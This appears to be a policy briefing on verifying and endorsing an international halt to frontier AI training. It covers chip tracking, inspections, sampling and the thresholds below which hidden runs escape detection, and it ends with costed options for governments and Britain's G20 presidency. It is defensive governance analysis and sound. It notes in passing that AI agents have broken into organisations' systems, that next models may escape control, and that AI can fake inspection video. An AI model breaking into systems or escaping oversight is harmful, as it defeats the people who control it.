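Endorsements alone did little in any of these cases. India's call for a standstill and the 46 declarations on seabed mining helped keep each issue under discussion, but neither stopped a state that wanted to proceed. Countries without the technology had more effect when they could do more than endorse, such as vote in the Whaling Commission or bring a case to the International Court. For AI, the nearest equivalents are control over chip supplies and over access to markets, and few governments have much of either.

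Many more governments could draft a treaty, and Britain has a useful precedent for this in its own history. It dropped its offensive biological weapons programme in the 1950s, so by the late 1960s it had expertise and no such programme to give up. In July 1969 it presented a draft convention in Geneva. When Nixon renounced biological weapons four months later, he endorsed the principles of the British draft.

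The British government wrote the first draft of the treaty but could not control its final terms. The British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, which might have helped to expose a violation, but the United States and the Soviet Union left this provision out of the text they agreed in 1971.

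## Checking that a halt is being kept

Any government that endorses a moratorium will have to explain how it would know whether other countries were keeping it. The Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned germ weapons but had no inspections, and it secretly ran a germ weapons programme for years. Governments would be more tempted to cheat on an AI moratorium.

Computing power is the best thing to check because advanced chips are expensive physical objects that very few companies can make, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. Researchers also cannot yet reliably verify a model's inner workings, according to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers.

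### The size of a violation

An H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a well-run job, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, therefore takes

**10²⁴ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 29,000 chip-days**

so 1,000 chips would finish it in about a month. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 chips for the same month. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts (MW), or 1 kilowatt per chip.

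| Training run | Chips to finish in a month | Power | Chips to finish in a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 1 MW | 80 | 0.08 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 10 MW | 800 | 0.8 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 100 MW | 8,000 | 8 MW |

A site drawing 100 MW uses as much electricity as roughly 300,000 British homes and would be very difficult to hide. Satellites can usually find a 10 MW site too, because it needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on such a small building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones.

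A 1 MW data centre has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a 0.1 MW one fits in a 12-metre container. Somebody could therefore hide a month-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but probably not one of 10²⁶. The 10 MW detection threshold is rough because it rests on a single study of public images. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities, and a state that worked hard at concealment might hide larger ones.

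The right-hand columns of the table are more worrying. In an ordinary race, a model that took a year to train might be out of date by the time it was finished. During a halt the frontier does not advance, so anyone cheating can train slowly at a much smaller site.

### Where chips are made and sold

New chips are the easiest thing to check. Inspectors at a few factories could record every advanced chip as it left and follow it to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this would work today, and if tracking failed, governments could stop production.

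Most of the practical tools come from research on American export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews methods that officials could introduce in about a year. Checking invoices and shipping records is the simplest, but forged documents can defeat it. A central register of serial numbers and owners would allow a stronger test, in which officials pick a chip at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver it to a nearby American embassy. Data centres already remove faulty chips, so an occasional request shouldn't disrupt them much.

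Chips can also help show where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its own secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have tested a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own.

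The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, and a capable state could interfere with the timing. It also covers only chips whose makers cooperate. An American system for Nvidia's exports would not cover Huawei's chips, so a halt that included China would need Chinese manufacturers to take part on the same terms.

In March 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. The bill is unrelated to a moratorium, but it would put in place part of the system needed to verify one.

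### Which data centres hold them

Chips that companies already own are harder to account for. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to their owners, but the sites it has identified hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. One per cent of those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month.

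A treaty would first require each country to declare its data centres. Inspectors would then visit, compare serial numbers with the declaration and look for anything missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as usable today, though they take a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring.

Inspectors also have to check that the equipment is real. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the scheme used non-working replicas with copied labels to stand in for servers that had already gone. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to switch machines on and check the chips' built-in identities as well as the labels. Live video is cheaper than a visit, but AI can now fake it, so they would have inspectors give staff unexpected instructions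 during the call.

Even perfect inspections of declared sites would miss undeclared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned this in Iraq, where it concentrated on the facilities the government had declared and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme. It has since used a much wider range of information about each country.

For AI, that information would include satellite images and electricity records. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices, but aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too. The number of sites to check also rises quickly as smaller ones are included. Researchers quoted by Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These figures exclude ordinary buildings that use as much electricity.

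### What the chips are running

After locating a data centre, inspectors still have to find out what it is doing. If a halt required every AI chip to be switched off, a power meter would be enough. But most proposals let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden training on the same machines. A commenter on *Is a pause enforceable?*, a LessWrong post about Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, rightly objects that allowing this use makes monitoring harder.

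Research on verifying claims about AI goes back to 2020, as Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recounts, but the first detailed design for checking training came three years later. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed this procedure:

1. Software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model it is working on, and records a digital fingerprint of the snapshot that nobody can alter later.
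2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the data and settings.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the fingerprints, and check that the developer's records would really have produced those snapshots.
4. Governments track chip sales, so that developers can't keep some chips out of the sample.

One snapshot is enough to expose a forbidden run. If the run uses a share q of all the chips, and each of those holds a snapshot, the chance that inspectors miss it after examining s chips is (1 − q)ˢ. To have a 90% chance of catching it, they must examine about

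**s = 2.3 / q**

If a company used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run, q would be 1% and inspectors would need to examine about 230 chips. Spreading the run over a year wouldn't help the company much, because it would use fewer chips at a time but face more rounds of inspection. Sampling can therefore catch slow runs that satellites miss, as long as the chips are on the register.

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each examining 1,000 chips a year, could catch training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. By Shavit's formula, catching a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 of today's 20.2 million chips would require examining about 46,000 chips a month, which would take about 560 inspectors. Assuming each inspector costs £200,000 a year, the total would be about £110 million a year, less than the cost of developing a leading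 model.

Verification is limited more by technology than by the number of inspectors. Many existing chips lack the security features that Shavit's design needs, and he had no reliable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its own research on verification adds that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

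Later researchers have therefore looked for methods that don't depend on the chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin School, suggests attaching separate devices to the network that links the chips, each recording a fingerprint of the data passing through it. The two countries would also build a neutral data centre, which both would inspect. There, a program agreed in advance would compare the developer's actual code and data with the fingerprints and release only a verdict, so neither side would see the other's secrets.

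Harack and colleagues think that such devices might take only months to design, build and install, while new features inside chips would take several years to spread. They judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose combining six kinds of evidence: security features in chips, network devices, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that cheaters could evade all the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. The methods that rely on people are available much sooner.

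Governments that wanted a halt before the verification technology was ready could use more intrusive methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could live beside the largest data centres, and operators could switch off any chips whose work they couldn't explain. These measures would be expensive and unpopular, but they wouldn't require a scientific breakthrough.

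### Whether forbidden research continues

The research restrictions would be the hardest part of MIRI's treaty to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of that few chips.

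But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a secret project would eventually need more chips. It would also need skilled people, and Scher estimates that tens of thousands have the relevant expertise. If the research became a crime, he expects the total effort to fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls this estimate speculative, and it depends heavily on humans still doing the research. Once AI systems can do most AI research, a secret project would need chips but few staff who might reveal it.

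Scher lists 28 possible methods for checking compliance and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most useful against secret projects. A whistleblower programme could follow the model of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could also offer asylum to the whistleblower's family. For declared companies, Scher favours automated review of research code, with people stepping in only when the software flags something.

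Some of these powers could do serious harm. A government that can search researchers' computers to enforce a treaty can also use that power against political opponents, and vague rules might stop harmless science. Protecting whistleblowers is much less dangerous in this way than monitoring staff or reading what people ask AI models, which is another reason to do it first.

### How ready the methods are

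| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who should have each chip | About a year | Incomplete for chips already sold |
| On-site inspection | Which chips a known site holds | Now | Labour; undeclared sites |
| Location signals | Roughly where a working chip is | About a year | Needs the maker's cooperation |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared sites | Now, above about 10 MW | Small sites |
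| Sampling of chip logs | Past training on registered chips | Needs research and secure chips | Older chips |
| Network devices and sensors | What a data centre is running | Months to a few years | Nobody has tested them at scale |
| New features in chips | The same, in more detail | Several years | Mutual distrust of chipmakers |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites and research | Now | Depends on who knows and who talks |
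| National intelligence | Secret sites and research | Now | Hard to share as evidence |

A government can already offer a credible way to detect large new data centres, but without putting people inside the known ones, it can't yet reliably show that they are all doing only permitted work.

### Is AI easier to hide than nuclear weapons?

Lord Markham made this objection in the House of Lords, and it is partly right. An article in Lawfare describes AI as one of the harder verification problems, though not an impossible one. Unlike uranium, a stolen model can be copied, and it fits on a few disks. Data centres also have many innocent uses, so finding one is weak evidence that a halt is being broken.

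But the objection doesn't distinguish between large and small training runs. A run that uses 10²⁶ FLOP in a month needs chips from a handful of suppliers and a site as conspicuous as many that nuclear inspectors look for, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can fit in an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which a method stops working its "breaking point". They find that as training runs get smaller, the search for hidden sites stops working before chip tracking or the monitoring of known sites does.

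Whether anyone can enforce a halt therefore depends largely on the threshold. Four of the eight proposals compared set a fixed limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A limit of 10²⁷ would be the easiest to check, since even a year-long run would draw about 80 MW. But it would stop very little, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a tenth of that compute to train, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. MIRI's limit would stop far more but is much harder to check.

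Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a heavy enough penalty is sufficient if the chance of detection is slightly above 50%. Three independent methods that each had a 30% chance of finding a violation would together have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³). Satellites and power records aren't independent, because both can miss a site for the same reason, its small size. Whistleblowers improve the odds of detection, because a site's size has little to do with whether its staff keep quiet. If a successful violator could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, governments would reasonably want much better odds than 66%.

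### Spread-out training, old chips and better algorithms

Another common objection is that checks on big data centres will soon be useless. It combines three claims, which deserve different answers.

Developers can divide a training run among many small sites connected over the internet, and MIRI found that its draft treaty had not dealt with this adequately. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes that countries register any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory or more computing power than 16 H100s. In the paper's simulations, this change nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and multiplied the number of sites needed by five.

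MIRI argues that such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, and that some of the technicians who visited them would surely talk. This is convincing for frontier-scale training, but less so near the treaty's limit, where 80 chips could finish a run in a year and very few people would have to know. Harack and colleagues more cautiously assume that training spread across many sites works almost as well as ordinary training. They still think verification is possible, but it would have to cover small data centres too.

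A moratorium that also restricted chip production would keep existing chips valuable, because newer chips would not overtake them as Shavit hoped. Existing chips also wear out slowly. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips cited by Avellar and Grunewald, operators replaced only about 0.45% a year because of faults. Chips that a country failed to declare at the start could still be working many years later, so the initial count of chips matters more than any later inspection.

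Better algorithms are the most serious threat to checking a halt. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed for a given capability halves every eight months, so it falls tenfold in about 27 months. A capability that today takes a month of training at a 100 MW site would then take a month at a 10 MW site, which is about the smallest that satellites reliably find. After another 27 months, a 1 MW site would be enough. If the halving time were four months, each tenfold drop would take just over a year.

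Baker and colleagues accept that governments probably can't hold back a fixed capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to control the newest capabilities while people prepare defences against them. On these figures, checks on large sites could support a halt of a year or two at today's frontier. A halt lasting decades would also need restrictions on research to slow algorithmic progress, and those are the hardest rules for inspectors to enforce.

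### What one state could build before a treaty

Many proposals depend on verification, but little research has been done on it. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical verification work aimed at international agreements, and that only about 15 engineers work on it full-time. He runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops verification tools and would benefit from more funding, so his figures need independent checking. If they are roughly right, the five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues had in mind have barely begun.

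He argues that £10 million would put Britain in the lead, and he wants AISI to set up a verification team. The institute already has some experience from working with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, on a trial of safety tests in which the tester and the developer keep their information secret from each other. The team could start by trying to defeat other people's designs, since few have faced a determined attacker.

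A state could also volunteer its own data centres for practice inspections. In 1988 and 1990, Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether a country could prove compliance without revealing secrets. It could repeat the exercise in a public computing centre, with inspectors trying to detect a forbidden training run that another British team had started. Even if the inspectors failed, the results would show which methods need more work.

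Other steps need only domestic law or planning rules. A government could register the advanced chips on its territory and protect people who report secret AI projects. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI data centres away from military sites, so that foreign inspectors could one day visit the data centres without seeing the military sites. Moving a data centre later would cost far more than choosing a different site now.

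None of this would make China or the United States accept inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two would check each other's enforcement, which is at least as much a political problem as a technical one. Researchers do have some contact. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how far the two countries could cooperate on verification. A government that had already tested inspections on itself could offer both countries a working procedure and records of where that procedure had gone wrong.

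## Choosing and wording a government's position

A cabinet can take any of six positions on a moratorium, numbered 0 to 5 on the scale. The best one depends on how dangerous the cabinet thinks the next models are, whether it thinks the United States and China could agree on a halt and verify it, and whether it thinks its own position would influence them.

| Position | Belief about risk | Belief about feasibility | Belief about own influence |
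|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Decline any limits | Small, or greater if rivals lead | Others would cheat | Comes from having strong AI |
| 1. Testing and standards only | Developers can fix what testers find | A checked halt is out of reach | Good testing changes what companies release |
| 2. Seek an agreed option to slow down | Serious but uncertain | Checks could work after some years of effort | The country can help to build them |
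| 3. Conditional commitment | The next models may escape control | The US and China might agree, and inspectors could check them | A promise, or inspectors, could change what the two expect |
| 4. Call for a moratorium outright | As at level 3, and waiting is dangerous | Agreement will come only after public pressure | The country has a voice but little to halt |
| 5. Halt at home | The country's own developers are a grave danger | Useful even if others continue | It is a leader, or others will copy it |

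Most governments are at level 1, but a government that accepts AISI's November warning about control can't easily hold the belief about risk that goes with that level. It may still have good reasons to stay at level 1, such as doubts about feasibility or its own influence, but it should say what those reasons are.

### What each position costs

No government has taken any of the last three positions, so what follows about their costs is inference from reactions to milder measures.

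A government that declines to endorse a moratorium loses no investment or access to models, and it pleases the present American administration. But it becomes a less credible go-between, especially with China, which favours international bodies for AI. Level 1 requires funding an institute that depends on companies that can withhold their models.

Level 2 is also cheap. Amodo's director wants £10 million for verification research, and investors have little reason to avoid a country because its engineers are learning to inspect data centres. The US government is more likely to object, since President Trump opposes international control of AI and may see preparations for a halt as a step towards it.

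A conditional commitment should not worry investors much, because it takes effect only if American and Chinese developers stop too. The danger is a quarrel with Washington, which could affect both investment and access to models at the same time. Reuters reported in April that five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, was careful to say that working with other middle powers should not be seen as weakening the country's relationship with the United States.

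A government may also worry that endorsing a moratorium would put its chip supply at risk. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* counts 24 signatories to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and computing. It finds that middle powers without a framework of their own align with the United States by default. A trade ministry would certainly ask whether the United States might exclude a member for endorsing a moratorium, though nothing suggests that it would.

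China would probably dislike the inspectors more than the halt. It would be much more hostile to a text that looked like an American plan to keep it behind. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) urges governments to take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become cover for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

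If the government called outright for a moratorium, companies planning data centres might also wait to see whether it was serious. The country would give up the most by halting development at home, because it would lose its frontier research. People there might still be able to use models trained abroad.

### A conditional endorsement

A government at level 3 could use wording like this, which is invented:

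> We support an international halt to any training that would put more than 10²⁵ FLOP of new computing into one AI model. We will enforce the halt on our territory, and on our companies abroad, from the day the United States and China both do so under mutual inspection. Meanwhile, we will open our data centres to trial inspections and train 40 inspectors for joint teams. The halt will last twelve months unless all parties renew it. Before then, the parties may raise the limit, up to threefold at a time, if experts they jointly appoint accept a safety case for models of that size. We will review this offer, and publish the result, by 30 November 2027.

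The moratorium stops only training, so people can keep using today's models. The limit covers all new computing put into a model, including post-training, so a company can't avoid it by dividing a run into stages. Developers can still repair faults in existing models, but they could also make those models somewhat more capable, which is the weakest point in the wording. Closing that gap would take a much lower limit and many more inspectors.

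**Threshold.** Some governments would prefer a higher compute threshold. Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026) describes a report by an Indian think tank that suggests 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP as an international reference point. A halt with a threshold in that range would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026. Even a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP could avoid detection by satellite if it were spread over a year, so the halt would need inspectors.

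**Named parties and trigger.** Naming the United States and China avoids a vague condition such as "all relevant countries". The two must also start the moratorium together, because if each promised to stop only after the other had, neither would stop. The trigger is their action rather than a danger sign because governments have not agreed on what would count as a danger sign.

The offer of verification is the only promise that takes effect immediately, so it is the best early evidence that the government intends to keep the others. At £200,000 each, 40 inspectors would cost £8 million a year.

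**Condition for resuming.** The parties can raise the limit in steps, without waiting for proof that AI in general is safe. CFG, a European think tank, made a similar suggestion in 2023. It put the "unknown frontier" at 10²⁵ FLOP and wanted governments to raise that threshold once they considered models above it safe. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of algorithmic progress, tripling the limit is equivalent to roughly one year's progress. If the experts accept no safety case, the halt still ends after twelve months unless all parties renew it.

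The government could review its position at the end of November 2027, when it will know what the G20 summit in Manchester achieved. It could gauge other governments' views earlier at the UN's dialogue on AI governance, which brings together all 193 member states. The next session is in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*.

### How an endorsement goes wrong

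| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| No named activity | Ministers support "a pause on dangerous AI", and two departments disagree about what would stop |
| Conditions that can never be met | The halt depends on "every country" or "proof of safety", and officials can't describe evidence that would be enough |
| No money or staff | The next budget has nothing for verification, and nobody works on it full-time |
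| Domestic policy that pulls the other way | The same government subsidises new sites for frontier training |
| A halt with no exit | The text has no expiry date and names nobody to judge when work can resume |

A lack of funding is easy to overlook because large announcements often combine several purposes. For example, the £500 million figure in Britain's November budget doesn't show how much AI testing will get. Staffing matters as much as funding. At a summit in India, the Malaysian minister Gobind Singh Deo warned that regulations exist only on paper without dedicated agencies to enforce them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. A promise to halt frontier AI development would need such agencies too.

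Campaigners can also wrongly see a contradiction between promoting AI adoption and endorsing a moratorium. In a written answer of 27 November, Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said Britain wanted to address the most critical AI risks "to drive adoption and enable growth". Encouraging hospitals and firms to adopt existing models is compatible with a halt to training new ones, but offering cheap electricity to a company that plans to train the next frontier model in Britain would not be.

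### Telling a new policy from new words

A useful test of a statement is whether it gives any official new instructions, money or legal powers. By this test, Burnham's announcements of 30 November had some effect, because they gave ministers a cabinet committee and required AISI to draft international standards. His four principles have not yet changed anything. He told MPs that they should be "the start of a conversation", according to the transcript Byrne published.

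The order in which a government plans to act also matters. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that British ministers want common international safeguards before they introduce a dedicated AI law. If international talks drag on, the principles could remain unenforceable at home for years. A bill giving AISI a right of access to models would be much stronger evidence of a new policy than another speech.

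A government can also change its policy without changing its stated position, as the American government did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models while denying any licensing requirement.

### A middle-sized state with a strong institute and one leading laboratory

A rough calculation can show which of a cabinet's beliefs matter most. Endorsing a moratorium is worthwhile if

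**N × v × g × Δ > C**

N is the country's population and v is the value of preventing one death, for which British transport officials use a little over £2 million. g is the fall in the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, after subtracting the harm from delay. Δ is how much the endorsement raises the chance of a halt, and C is the cost of endorsing. Nobody has measured g or Δ, so the values here are invented.

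Suppose a country of 60 million people has a laboratory close behind the world's leaders, and safety research during a one-year halt would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, with today's death rate, a cut of about 0.5 points makes up for a year's delay, which leaves g at 1 point. A halt would then be worth 60 million × £2 million × 1%, or £1.2 trillion, to this country.

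The cabinet can rule out a halt at home, because the leading companies would carry on and global frontier work would fall very little. An outright call for a moratorium would have no advantage over a conditional one, and it would give the laboratory reason to fear having to stop alone. The cabinet is left to choose between making a conditional commitment and seeking an option to slow down.

| | Washington tolerates the commitment | Washington retaliates |
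|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance of a halt | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected benefit | £1.2 billion | £120 million |
| Cost of endorsing | £100 million | £1 billion |
| Recommendation | Conditional commitment | Seek an option to slow down, and fund verification |

The American reaction affects both the benefits and the drawbacks of endorsement. If the United States cut the institute off from new models, businesses would get them late and investors might postpone data centres. The institute would also lose some of the expertise that makes its inspectors useful. Before it publishes anything, the cabinet should therefore ask American officials privately how they would react. It could also endorse the moratorium jointly with other countries, which would make retaliation harder.

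The laboratory's lost income matters less than its lobbyists would suggest. If a worldwide halt would cost the laboratory £5 billion, raising the chance of that halt by one in 1,000 would cost it only £5 million in expectation.

Doubts about safety research matter far more. If a year's halt would cut the risk by less than 0.5 points, g is negative and the country should not endorse a halt, even if endorsing one has no drawbacks of its own. Δ could also be negative, for example if an early endorsement made the US government more determined to refuse.

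### A small state with neither

A country of 5 million people with no institute and no frontier laboratory has nothing to halt, so a conditional promise to stop training would be empty. It could instead call for a moratorium outright and promise not to host frontier training that other countries had banned. That promise has some value because companies may try to move their work abroad.

With the same g, a halt would be worth £100 billion to this country. If its endorsement raised the chance of a halt by 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit would be £1 million. If no investment is at stake and endorsing costs only £200,000 in diplomats' time, the government should call for the moratorium, preferably alongside its neighbours, since a joint call would attract more attention.

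Suppose an American company offers to build a data centre worth £40 million a year to the country, but says it will withdraw if the government endorses a halt. The government should first ask what the site is for, because a moratorium on training would not affect a centre that only runs existing models. If the site is for frontier training, £1 million is not enough to justify losing it. The government should stop at level 2 and accept the data centre on condition that international inspectors can visit it.

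That answer changes if the cabinet also counts the lives of foreigners. Across 8 billion people, the same tiny rise in the chance of a halt would save 800 lives on average, worth £1.6 billion. The middle-sized state would then also do better to endorse even if it faced retaliation, because its benefit would rise from £120 million to £16 billion. Ministers rarely value foreign lives as much as their own citizens' lives, though most governments give them some weight. But a figure of 1 in 100,000 is only a guess, so a cabinet should use the calculation to find out which beliefs affect the decision rather than treat the result as precise.

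### Advice on Britain's G20 presidency

Burnham wants international safeguards in place before the Manchester summit in November 2027. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, warns that the timetable could shift dramatically, judging by Burnham's first four months in office. Even if it holds, models will change a great deal in the eleven months before the summit. At METR's doubling rate, their time horizons would grow about eightfold.

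Analysts disagree about whom Britain should approach first. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, December 2026), Krasodomski argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the United States and China on board. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, October 2026) concentrates on other middle powers and finds that they increasingly recognise the need to cooperate.

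Rogers (2026), in *Britain’s chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth*, worries that Britain may inherit a G20 that talks but doesn't act, because the United States boycotted its 2025 summit and prefers deals made through Washington. The Commonwealth is a sensible place to seek early support. Five of the 20 countries behind the September call on frontier AI are members, as is India, which did not sign. But neither the United States nor China belongs to the Commonwealth, so an agreement there could only be a first step.

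Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about Google DeepMind, says in the Chatham House interview *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that regulation is urgent but that Europe will have to follow the American lead. If he is right, Britain should spend most of its effort in Washington.

The sharpest contrast with Krasodomski's advice comes from *Breaking the deadlock* (March 2026), published by his own institute, Chatham House. It describes international coordination on AI as close to impossible because the United States and China put national advantage before cooperation, and it advises states and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and plan how to coordinate afterwards. Since March, AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems and Trump and Xi have discussed AI, which gives some reason for more optimism. However, the declarations that followed the summer's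 incidents were mild, so even a crisis might not produce an agreement. Drafting a text in advance makes sense on both views.

Britain's best asset is probably its AI testing. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a middle power could gain more control over AI by specialising in one part of the supply chain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain could lead the world in exporting AI assurance, the business of checking that systems are safe, and thereby gain influence over AI development. Inspecting data centres would be a natural extension of that work, though the committee was writing about assurance in general, not a moratorium.

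Burnham's plan faces considerable obstacles. Enikos (2026), a Greek news site summarising a Politico report on it, lists American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. The G20 also works by consensus, so the United States could block any text that supported a halt.

This advice implies that Britain should prepare two texts. The Manchester Compact could contain measures that all G20 members might accept, such as the Strategic Foresight Group's proposal, described in Free Press Journal, to require that AI incidents be reported within 72 hours. A separate declaration, open to any country, could cover thresholds, inspection and the means to slow development. Britain could draft it with middle powers in the spring and show it to Washington and Beijing before the UN meeting in May. Countries ready to make a conditional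 commitment could then add one in Manchester, even if the United States refused to discuss a halt there.
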